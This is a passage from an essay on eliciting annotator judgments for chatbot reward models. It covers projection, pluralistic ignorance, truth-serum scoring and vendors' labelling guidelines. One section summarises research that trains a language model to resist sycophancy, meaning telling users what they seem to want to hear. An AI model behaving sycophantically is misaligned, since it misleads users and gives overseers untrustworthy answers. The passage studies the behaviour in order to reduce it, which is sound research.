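The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that using oneself as evidence about others can be rational. Suppose a student knows nothing about how others would respond to the advertising board and considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after observing $k$ people who agree out of $n$, her best estimate of the share who would agree is

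$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If she has observed only herself, her estimate should be 67% if she agreed and 33% if she refused. This difference is slightly larger than the one Ross and colleagues found. If she also knows how ten friends would respond, her own choice should change the estimate by only one-thirteenth, or about 8 points. Projection becomes a mistake when people give themselves more weight than they would give another person they know equally well.

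Some projection in elections seems to be rational in this sense. About 71% of Rothschild and Wolfers' respondents expected their own candidate to win their state. In a close race, voters who relied on a poll of 11 people that included themselves, and had no other bias, would expect their own candidate to win 63% of the time. Their full model explains about half of the difference in expectations between the two parties' supporters.

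Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, designed an experiment in which this defence would not work. They recruited 1,566 people online for a tedious task, counting symbols in a grid. One group of workers did 5 rounds and another did 20, and both groups then said how many more they would do for a bonus. On average, the fresh workers were willing to do 10.6 more rounds per dollar and the tired ones 6.8. Other participants, the predictors, did the same task and guessed these averages, earning 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of the actual average.

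Predictors were accurate about workers who had done as many rounds as they had. But fresh predictors guessed that tired workers would do 10.2 rounds per dollar, 50% too high, and tired predictors guessed 8.4 for fresh workers, 21% too low. The fresh predictors may not have known how unpleasant the task would become. The tired predictors had been fresh less than half an hour earlier, so their 21% error is a cleaner measure of projection.

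One group of predictors guessed how much fresh workers would be willing to work, once while fresh themselves and again when tired. Their average guess fell from an accurate 10.8 rounds per dollar to 8.7. They had learned nothing new about fresh workers between the two guesses, so rational inference can't explain the drop. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimated that predictors' own willingness to work had a weight of 0.23 in their guesses under a cautious assumption about how burdensome the work was, and 0.41 under another plausible assumption.

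The result suggests that annotators who label abusive posts all day may set most-people labels for offence and distress too low. By the two-hundredth insult, they may feel very little and predict that most people would feel little too, even though they know that users won't have read the other 199. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest putting forecasters in a similar state to the people they are predicting. For annotators, this could mean working short shifts or seeing abusive posts mixed with ordinary ones.

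Even when annotators reason well in using their own views to predict other people's, their average prediction will still be skewed towards the views of the annotator pool. For example, the average prediction of 50 annotators in Milan will lean towards views common in Milan.

### Pluralistic ignorance

Annotators can also misjudge other people in ways unrelated to their own reactions. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch cite an experiment by Shane Frederick in which people generally overestimated what others would pay for goods. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view but believe that most of the others don't.

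*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would. Some respondents may have exaggerated their generosity, so 43% might be closer to the share who would actually pay. But as a prediction of what others would tell a survey, it was 26 points too low and made a majority look like a minority. If annotators shared this belief, most would wrongly answer no when asked whether most people would be willing to give.

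People can misjudge others' views because they see what others say and do but have to guess what they think. Suppose a manager tells a sexist joke and the whole team laughs politely, though most of them dislike it. Each person now has evidence that the others enjoyed it. An annotator who remembers such scenes will underestimate how many people a similar joke offends. Where people feel pressure to show outrage, as in some online communities, an annotator would overestimate the number instead. Labels based on how "most people" would feel will therefore tend to reflect the reactions people feel safe showing.

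Asking about friends may not help uncover reactions that people hide. Galesic and colleagues suggest that respondents who won't admit to supporting an unpopular candidate may be willing to say that their friends do, but this works only if the friends have told them.

### The third-person effect

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that mass media influence others more than themselves. It is most relevant to labels of harm. An annotator may say that an advertisement for a crash diet wouldn't make her feel worse about her body but would make most people feel worse about theirs. Annotators would then report more harm when asked about most people than when asked about their own reactions, even if the pool of annotators were perfectly representative.

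We can't tell from this gap which label is wrong. In *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004), Douglas and Sutton had people read persuasive messages, then compared how much they thought attitudes had changed with how much attitudes had actually changed. Participants judged the effect on others fairly well but underestimated the effect on themselves. If the same is true of harmful content, the most-people label would be more accurate. But distress differs from persuasion because people usually notice when something upsets them and may not notice when their opinion shifts.

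Projection and the third-person effect can occur together. Suppose one annotator rates her own distress at a post as 0 and most people's as 1, while another rates both as 2. The second predicts more distress because she feels more distress herself, which is projection. Their own ratings average 1 and their predictions average 1.5. If the two represent the population and report their feelings accurately, their predictions are on average half a point too high, which is the third-person effect. Numb annotators would project their low distress onto others, so the two errors could partly cancel, but a developer can't count on that without survey results.

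### Which content is safest

None of these studies tested predictions about chatbot answers, so any ranking of content by risk is an inference from them. Most-people labels should be most reliable for common reactions that people express openly. Annotators have often heard friends complain that a message was too long, a joke fell flat or a shop assistant was rude. They have also seen these reactions in people unlike themselves, and people have little reason to hide them.

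Predicting private and stigmatised reactions should be much riskier. Few people know how their colleagues feel about pornography, or whether a joke about suicide would hurt a friend who has never mentioned having been suicidal. Annotators with little evidence about others will probably rely more on their own reactions or on stereotypes. Predicting reactions to political content is also risky, even though people discuss politics constantly, because those who speak up may be unrepresentative and annotators may all have picked up the same caricature of the other side. The poor predictions of what supporters of other parties would find offensive about abortion fit this pattern.

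## Methods that ask for both the annotator's answer and a prediction

A developer can also ask the same annotator both whether a joke offends her and what percentage of the other annotators it will offend. Dražen Prelec of MIT based a payment scheme on this pair of questions in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). He and two colleagues later used the same pair to find correct answers when most of a crowd is wrong.

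### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec wanted to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Her score is

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}}_{\text{prediction}}$$

where $k$ is the answer she gave, $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave it, $\bar{y}_k$ is the average share that people predicted (a geometric mean), and $y_j$ is her own prediction for answer $j$. The information term is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction term is zero when her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

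Suppose annotators believe that a joke is either harsh, offending 90% of people, or mild, offending 60%. Before reading it, they put the odds at 4 to 3 that it is harsh. An annotator who takes offence treats her reaction as evidence that the joke is harsh. Using Bayes' rule, she raises the probability to two-thirds and predicts that 80% of people will take offence. An annotator who doesn't mind the joke lowers the probability to one-quarter and predicts that 67.5% will. The joke is mild, so 60% take offence, but the average prediction is 75%.

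| | Offended, predicts 80% | Not offended, predicts 67.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Information term | −0.22 | +0.50 |
| Prediction term | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.32 | +0.49 |

The annotators who didn't mind the joke score well because 40% gave their answer, but people had predicted about 25%. The whole group's scores add up to zero.

Nobody knows this result in advance, so an annotator has to choose the answer she expects to score best. The offended annotator expects 80% to say yes. She expects the average prediction to be lower, 77.5%, because some others won't mind the joke and will predict less offence than she does. The annotator who doesn't mind it expects 32.5% to say no and the average prediction for no to be 24%. Both expect their true answer to be more common than people predict, so both do best by giving it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if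 everyone else is honest. Everyone reporting the opposite of what they felt is also an equilibrium, because the scores would be the same.

The scheme depends on the kind of projection that Dawes defended as rational. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found this projection in all three experiments. For example, people who reported more heads in a series of coin flips also predicted that others would report more.

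Prelec's proof also assumes a common prior, meaning that all annotators start with the same beliefs about how people react and differ only because of their own reactions. The developer doesn't have to know what those beliefs are. Finally, the proof requires a large pool of annotators. A developer can't work out the required size because it depends on the annotators' prior beliefs, but three labels per item is clearly too few, since each answer then moves the actual share by 33 percentage points.

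### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the two questions to combine answers instead of paying for them. Its rule is to choose the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 60% say yes, and the average prediction is that 75% will. A majority vote picks yes. But 40% say no when only 25% were predicted to, so the rule picks no, which is correct.

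The rule works here because both groups predict a lot of yes answers. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will say Philadelphia, and those who say Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree. Asking people how confident they are doesn't help, since the two groups were about equally confident.

*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) gives a more general argument with the same structure as the joke example. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these percentages, but aren't sure whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a percentage in between. The correct answer will therefore be more common than predicted, whether it is yes or no. With three or more options, several answers can be more common than predicted, so this comparison alone may not identify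 the correct one.

Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The improvement varied by subject. Errors fell by 48% in the state capitals study but only 14% in the general knowledge study, which was the one study that used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In that study, the average predicted split was between 40% and 60% on 81% of items, compared with 22% in the other studies. When predictions are close to an even split, the rule gives nearly the same result as a majority vote. A developer who hires from Mechanical Turk might get similarly uninformative predictions.

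Price judgments of artworks show the error that the rule corrects. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each of them leans towards a low price when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. Under the rule, about 25% of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive.

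Hosseini and colleagues extended the rule to rankings without asking people to predict the share of votes for every possible order. They asked 720 Mechanical Turk workers 60 questions about the populations of countries, the box-office earnings of films and the prices of paintings. Each question had four options. Some workers named only the top option, and others ranked all four. Most workers also predicted the most common answer or ranking among the other participants.

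Workers' own answers and their predictions of the most common answer were each about as inaccurate as random guessing, which would name the wrong top option 75% of the time. Combining the two produced significantly fewer errors. When workers gave rankings for both questions, the combined method also outperformed six standard voting rules that used three times as many votes but no predictions. If a developer can make only one question more detailed, the results favour the prediction question. Asking workers to name a top option and predict a full ranking worked better than asking them to give a full ranking and predict the top option, and took about as long.

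The method did need some known answers, which the researchers took from 15 of the 60 questions to work out how to convert rankings into percentages. In *SP-Rank* (2026), a larger dataset on the same three subjects, people saw four or five items at a time from a list of 50 or 36. Again, adding their predictions improved the reconstruction of the whole list in every subject.

### Applying the rule to feelings

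All these questions have an answer that a majority can get wrong. But the reactions of a large representative pool already give the population share, so the rule has no mistake to correct. If 60% say that a joke offends them and the average prediction is 75%, the rule would pick "not offensive" because the joke offends fewer people than predicted, even though it offends a majority. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to treat the joke as harmless.

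The rule makes more sense if the developer asks annotators whether most people would take offence, then asks how many of the other annotators will say yes. The first question has a correct answer, and the majority can be wrong about it. In a climate survey, for example, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would pay to fight global warming. An annotator who has read that survey knows that most people would pay and that most annotators will say otherwise. If enough annotators are like her, the rule should find the right answer. But another annotator may say yes only because she would pay and assumes that everyone is like her, so her answer adds no knowledge of the public. None of the studies by Prelec and his co-authors asked about feelings, and they acknowledge that the rule can do no better than the evidence people have. Hardly any annotator may have evidence about other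 people's private reactions.

Pandita and colleagues argue that the truth serum is less suited to subjective social media posts because it requires experts to agree on a single truth. This is a good objection to the surprisingly popular rule but a less convincing one to the truth serum, which Prelec designed for subjective answers and which can reward both offended and unoffended annotators for honesty. The bigger problem is that the truth serum assumes a common prior. Republicans and Democrats, who misjudged each other's reactions to comments about abortion, probably don't start with the same beliefs about how people react. Frank and colleagues also warn that political bias might affect how well the truth serum works on polarised questions.

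Both answers are still useful if the developer keeps them separate. In the joke example, the annotators overestimated offence by 15 percentage points, so most-people labels for similar jokes are probably too high as well. A developer that can afford to survey the public about only some items could start with those where the two answers differ most.

The gap between answers and predictions is easiest to interpret when annotators predict each other's answers, because both figures then describe the same people. If they predict the public's answers, a gap could mean they are wrong about the public or differ from it. Some of the gap may also come from annotators putting too much weight on one or two answers, a tendency Chung and colleagues observed. Annotators can also manipulate their predictions on controversial subjects. Under the surprisingly popular rule, someone who wants a joke labelled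 offensive could answer yes and predict that almost nobody else will. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to their truth serum scores.

### Paying annotators by their scores

Frank and colleagues tested such payments on Mechanical Turk. Workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned one cent for each heads they reported. In the control group of 2,032 workers, only 43% of reported flips were tails, so some workers evidently lied. Another 1,822 workers could also earn 50 cents if their truth-serum score was in the top third, and they reported 47% tails. Honest reports would average about 50%, so the apparent cheating was a little over half lower in this group.

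The scoring formula may have contributed little to the increase in honesty. Workers didn't see how the score was calculated. They read that researchers at MIT had helped develop an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this threat alone might explain the increase. In a similar experiment with dice, workers who saw a live score beside each option were not significantly more honest about their rolls than workers who had only read about the algorithm. Extra pay without the algorithm did not increase honesty.

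These workers also had an obvious reason to lie, and in the same direction. Annotators who label jokes usually earn the same whatever they answer, and are more likely to be careless or to give the answer they think the developer wants. In an experiment closer to their situation (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011), crowd workers answered questions about a website's content. They were more accurate when financial incentives also required them to think about how their peers would respond. The truth serum was one of these incentives. But the questions had correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that such payments improve reports of feelings.

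Another scheme, the peer truth serum, asks annotators only for their own answers. It pays an annotator only if her answer matches that of one other annotator, and it pays more if the matching answer is rare according to published figures. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, this scheme corrected biases that workers shared and increased accuracy by up to 80%.

Paying for agreement alone would be easier still, but annotators would learn to conform. The table shows what the two annotators from the earlier example would expect to earn under three schemes if everyone else were honest. Plain agreement pays 1 for a match. The peer truth serum pays 1 divided by the answer's published share, which here is 75% for yes and 25% for no.

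| Annotator | Answer | Plain agreement | Peer truth serum | Truth serum, information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offended | Yes (honest) | 0.800 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| Offended | No | 0.200 | 0.80 | −0.33 |
| Not offended | Yes | 0.675 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| Not offended | No (honest) | 0.325 | 1.30 | 0.19 |

Under plain agreement, the annotator who doesn't mind the joke doubles her expected pay by claiming to be offended. If everyone like her did the same, the labels would show that the joke offends 100% of people, and annotators would agree perfectly. Under the other two schemes, both annotators can expect to earn more by answering honestly. But the peer truth serum depends on the published figures. If those were 50% yes and 50% no, the annotator who doesn't mind the joke would again earn about twice as much by lying.

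Paying annotators to agree with each other about how most people would feel has a similar effect. An annotator who knows that most people would mind a joke, but expects her colleagues to say they wouldn't, earns more by giving the same wrong answer.

Few annotators will work through a logarithmic formula before answering, so they have to take the developer's word that honest answers will earn them more. In a review of truth-serum schemes, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

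### Training a language model with the truth serum

Language models can also learn to conform. People often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they seem to want to hear. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum as a training reward to counteract this.

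The researchers gave a small model true-or-false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. For every question, the model wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The researchers treated the responses as a pool of annotators, scored each with Prelec's formula, and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. The scoring didn't use known correct answers or human preferences. If all 64 responses gave the same answer and predicted that everyone would give it, they earned nothing, so agreeing with the user brought no reward by itself.

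Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions, and afterwards on 4%. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding the model for correct answers instead reduced changed answers to 5%. Training on written examples with correct answers reduced them to 1% and used about one-eightieth of the computing power. The truth serum is therefore mainly useful where correct answers are scarce.

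The method worked less well on other models. Of four others of similar size, only one changed its answers significantly less often on these questions, and only under one of the two sets of instructions. All five models kept their answers longer when a user pushed back over several turns, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

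It is also unclear why the method works. Without the prediction term, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. With only the prediction term, it improved nearly as much as with the full score, even though that term doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two possible explanations but test neither.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other payment schemes as rewards. The peer truth serum reduced sycophancy about as much as Prelec's formula. Two versions of a scheme designed for small groups, which rewards matching a peer but gives no premium for rare answers, did not reduce it significantly. They suspect that the premium explains the difference, since without it a group loses no reward by drifting towards the user's view. But these two versions also gave noisier scores, which could explain the result equally well.

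The 64 responses came from one model with the same instructions, so Mytsyk and colleagues could reasonably assume a common prior. A developer can't assume one for human annotators with different politics. The reward also favours the model's existing beliefs, so it would preserve a mistaken one about how people feel. The instructions asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", but the formula compared the prediction with the model's own 64 answers. A developer would create the same mismatch by asking human annotators about most people and paying them based on how well their predictions matched the other annotators' answers. Annotators who understood the scheme would then predict their colleagues' answers instead of the public's.

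## What labellers for deployed systems are asked to do

Developers of deployed systems tend to give annotators pages of instructions, which may ask how the annotator feels in one place and how other people would feel in another, whereas researchers running an experiment can give each group of annotators a single question. The published instructions can still be grouped roughly by whose reaction the developer wants, though few mention "most people".

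### Other people's reactions

The closest thing to a large-scale most-people question comes from web search. The people who rate Google's search results follow a public manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), which requires them to represent people in their "rating locale", meaning the language and location Google assigns them, and to set aside their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views".

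A Google rater in Lyon who hates hunting still has to judge how well a page about hunting would serve French people who searched for it. She may draw on her own experience, because Google lists experience as "an ordinary user in your rating locale" among the things a rater needs. But she has to use it as knowledge about the people around her and set her own opinions aside. Separating the two is hard, as it was for Hube and colleagues' crowd workers.

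Google at least names a population, but its instruction to represent the locale's "cultural standards" is hard to apply when people there disagree. An American rater can't represent both Republicans and Democrats with one rating of a page about abortion.

Google adopted this wording in December 2019. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* reports that the heading had previously told raters to represent "the User" and that the ban on personal opinions was new.

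Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that Google has about 16,000 raters, who all work for outside vendors and must take a test on the manual. No single rating changes a page's ranking. Google combines the ratings from many searches into a score from 0 to 100, which helps it decide whether a change improved its ranking systems. Court records show that Google also trains those systems on the ratings, which makes the ratings similar to the labels used to train a reward model.

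Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, asks about other people through its definition of a toxic comment. Its Perspective service, which scores how toxic comments are, will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". In an older version of that page, the comment had to be likely to make "you" leave, and people rated comments from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy".

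An annotator who reads "you" may report her own reaction, or she may take the word to mean people in general. "Someone" makes her think about others, but only one person has to react for the answer to be yes. If each of a thousand readers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being driven away by a comment, the chance that at least one leaves is 63%.

The annotators may not have worked from the public definition. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelling scheme had an "or" where the definition implies an "and", so an annotator could call a comment toxic for being rude even if she thought nobody would leave the discussion over it. The scores also don't match the share of people who find a comment toxic. In a 2021 study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed that content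 was toxic when Perspective rated it 90% likely to be.

OpenAI used a similar threshold in 2022 when it evaluated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators gave a text 1 point for toxicity if it was slightly toxic or "could be considered toxic by some people", and 2 points if it was "unambiguously toxic" (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

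"Someone" and "some people" can both refer to a minority, which makes sense when the question is about harm. If labellers were asked how most people would feel, a joke that badly hurts one reader in ten would pass, but a company might still not want its chatbot to tell it.

### Annotators' own preferences

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes own-reaction labels collected for a research dataset, not a product. The 1,500 participants talked to language models about topics they chose themselves and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". As is usual in descriptive labelling, the researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. For some conversations, participants had to pick a subject on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

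PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each was a real user judging answers to her own questions. OpenAI's annotators mostly judged answers to customers' questions. For borderline cases, their instructions told them to consider which output they would "rather receive" from a customer assistant. The annotator therefore gave her own preference, but in a situation she had to imagine. Of the 19 annotators who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was 65 or older. If a retired American customer wanted help with a letter, the choice between two drafts probably depended on what much younger people abroad would like to receive.

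Under the same instructions, annotators also had to predict harm. If two outputs were about equally helpful but harmful in different ways, annotators had to rank the one "more likely to cause harm to an end user" lower. So in a single comparison, an annotator might consult her own taste and then try to predict how the outputs would affect someone else.

Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom that year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were also honest. One worker could take "harmless" to mean that a response didn't bother him, while another might think of what it could do to a vulnerable teenager, and the label would look the same either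 way.

### The developer's criteria

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces NVIDIA's labelling guidelines for an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons between chatbot responses, which NVIDIA used to train reward models.

NVIDIA's annotators rate each response for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before they compare the two. Helpfulness counts most in the comparison, followed by correctness and then coherence. Length and complexity should normally matter only as tie-breakers. The guidelines allow some "personal preference", but only when an annotator judges one response slightly better. An annotator who considers the two responses equal should slightly prefer the shorter one. Annotators must avoid phrases like "I think that" when explaining a helpfulness rating.

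Nearly all of this is prescriptive labelling, but the complexity rating depends on a prediction about other people. A response counts as advanced if an "average adult" who doesn't work or study in the field would not understand it. This is fairly safe to ask annotators to predict, since most people have seen others fail to follow a technical explanation.

The guidelines barely cover offence, because annotators skip any task that asks for hate speech, sexually explicit material or other unsafe content. They also skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice. The dataset therefore leaves out much of the material for which it would matter most whether annotators label their own reaction or how they think most people would feel.

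### What companies leave out

NVIDIA's openness is unusual. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how skewed the annotator pools are.

Published instructions can also mislead readers about how training data was labelled if they come from a different stage of the work. The excerpts that OpenAI printed are from its final evaluations, in which truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness for most tasks. Annotators labelling the reward model's training data had put helpfulness first.

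Even a developer may not know exactly what its annotators were told. NVIDIA hired its annotators through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's more often rated a response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues could only guess why. They suspect that Scale AI may have trained people, deliberately or not, to judge more decisively, but Translated's annotators may also have had easier prompts, for which the responses differed less in quality.

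Recruiting annotators from many countries doesn't guarantee a mixed pool either. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on NVIDIA's dataset, but 85% of those who compared answers to general questions were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's labelling procedures and the demographics of its annotators are undocumented. Jigsaw also updated the model from time to time without version numbers, so researchers who compare scores from different years may be comparing different models.

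Xu and colleagues want developers to treat preference data as survey data by defining the population they care about, recruiting annotators to quotas, and weighting the results to correct any remaining imbalance. They also want developers to release each annotator's labels along with the averages, as NVIDIA eventually did for an earlier dataset.

### Three reasons to listen to annotators

A developer who follows all this advice may still not know which question to ask, because that depends on why the annotators' answers should count. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for those answers.

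Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. An annotator in this role tries to answer as the designers would, and they can overrule her if they think she got it wrong.

Annotators may also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. The designers then have a reason to change their minds when annotators disagree with them. Coyne puts the question "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" in this category.

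Finally, annotators may have authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the developer must follow because of the people its members represent, even if nobody can show that the decisions are correct.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of wording | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designers' own labels, or agreement | A single answer is usually enough |
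| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know", is this output true? | Agreement | A single answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | As a percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "As a representative of the community", how would you weigh these values? | Not by agreement or the designers' labels | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

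Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. He sees Anthropic's early data as evidence, because the company chose crowd workers for the quality of their conversations rather than their agreement and hoped to draw on the wisdom of the crowd.

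Roles can also conflict in a way that Coyne calls self-defeat. OpenAI asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, presumably because they might notice things the researchers would miss. But it also scored applicants on how often they flagged the same texts as the researchers. Someone who flagged an insult that the researchers didn't recognise would have lost points for it.

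Some combinations work, though. If designers only want to track what a community thinks, annotators who predict the community's views are also doing what the designers want. Google's instructions to raters fit this description. The word "represent" suggests authority, but raters who have to leave out their own opinions are not representatives in the way legislators are. Google decides what a good result is, and the raters provide evidence about whether people in their locale would be well served.

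### Why agreement is the wrong test for a population's views

Suppose 60% of French adults find each joke in a set offensive, and a developer asks a representative pool of annotators to label the jokes by their own reactions. Two annotators picked at random will agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa will be about 0. The labels are still sound, because with enough annotators they will show the 60–40 split very accurately. The developer could raise kappa by dismissing the people who keep disagreeing with the majority, but the labels would then exaggerate how offensive the jokes are.

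NVIDIA cleans its labels by discarding outlying scores and sometimes whole pairs of responses. Three to five annotators compare each pair on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The researchers average the three scores that lie closest together. If those three are more than 2 points apart, they drop the pair, on the grounds that it was too subjective or that an annotator overlooked something.

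If three of five annotators answer −3 and the other two answer +3, the three scores closest together are all −3. The dataset then records a unanimous, strong preference for the first response, although the annotators split 60–40. If only three people had rated the pair and one had disagreed this strongly, the pair would have been dropped. The weighted kappa for the finished dataset is 0.89, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. The procedure is defensible for judging which response follows the user's instructions better, since a lone dissenter may well have missed a mistake, but it is unsuitable for finding out how many people like each response because it discards disagreement.

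Coyne's warning about agreement needs qualifying for most-people labels. If annotators have the same population in mind and understand "most" the same way, low agreement does show that many of them are wrong. High agreement, however, may only reflect a shared misperception. If the developer asks for a percentage, even annotators who predict well will differ somewhat, and the spread of their answers shows how uncertain they are.

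Company experts' ratings can't safely replace agreement among annotators. Ding Wang and colleagues compared safety ratings from a large, diverse crowd with those of trust-and-safety specialists, whose ratings developers usually treat as the truth. The disagreements followed patterns in the content and structure of the conversations and in the reasons people gave. The researchers propose interpreting the experts' ratings in light of the crowd's disagreement rather than trying to eliminate that disagreement. An expert may know a company's policy on insults and still misjudge how many people a particular insult would upset.

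### Whether annotators can speak for themselves

Asking annotators how most people would feel has a drawback that accuracy tests won't detect. When a deaf annotator says that a joke about deafness hurts her, she speaks for herself. If the developer asks her how most people would feel, she has to report on a hearing majority, and the honest answer may be that they wouldn't mind. On the authority view, this looks like an injustice, because it takes away her standing to object and has her report other people's indifference instead.

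The reply is that an individual annotator had little authority over the system to lose. Coyne thinks it implausible that she has such authority simply because a company hired her. Annotators can acquire it only as a random or representative group, and the company probably also has to agree to be bound by their decisions. OpenAI's contractors, who were mostly under 35 and had passed a test of agreement with the researchers, met neither condition. PRISM came closer to having a representative group. Its British and American samples, each with a target of at least 300 people, matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained.

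The reply is convincing about authority but doesn't address evidence. A deaf annotator may know better than anyone else in the pool how such a joke would affect deaf users. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, to argue that outsiders often can't anticipate the harms a group will suffer. He therefore thinks that, for finding harms, including a wide range of annotators matters more than matching the population's exact proportions. A developer who recruits such a pool for its knowledge but asks only how most people would feel is telling annotators to leave that knowledge out of their labels.

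The most-people question also doesn't give the public authority over the labels, because the public hasn't decided anything if 50 contractors have guessed what it thinks. Coyne warns against what he calls misattribution, where a company describes its labels as the judgement of experts or of the public while its own staff still control the result. When the chatbot then causes harm, some of the blame seems to fall on people who had very little say.

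### Separate questions for separate qualities

Coyne's main advice is that developers should split annotation into separate dimensions and recruit, instruct and check annotators differently for each, instead of looking for one labelling process that suits everything.

The two notifications about the World Cup final, "Champions! Italy are on top of the world" and "Italy beat France to win the World Cup", differ in tone. Coyne would largely leave tone to the company, since it's the company's product and no one else has much claim to decide. To check that Italy won, the developer needs annotators who know or can look it up. To find out whether the first version would strike French users as gloating, it needs either a representative sample of French users or people who can predict their reactions. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or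 refuse to answer, Coyne recommends giving a representative group authority over the decision. Although who won has a factual answer, he thinks refusing to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

If an annotator only picks the better notification, one label combines all of these considerations. She may choose the second because she dislikes exclamation marks, but the reward model may learn from her choice that French users are easily offended.

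PRISM gives some support for treating these dimensions differently. Before the conversations began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Whether a model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A small pool of labellers could probably stand in for the public on the importance of accuracy, but it would be much less reliable on whether a chatbot should share its users' values.

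NVIDIA's guidelines partly separate annotators' judgments by having them rate five qualities individually. But the same people rate all five under the same instructions, and then combine them into one preference.

Separate processes cost more, and Coyne accepts that at some point another one won't be worth adding. They also don't settle how much each dimension should count. If the cheerful notification is more fun but annoys a third of French users, somebody has to decide whether the fun is worth the annoyance. Coyne points out that every reward model with a single score already contains such a trade-off, whether or not anyone chose it. He suggests asking about the weights, as about the labels, whether they should come from the designers, from evidence or from people with the authority to set them.

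## Telling differences in values from noise

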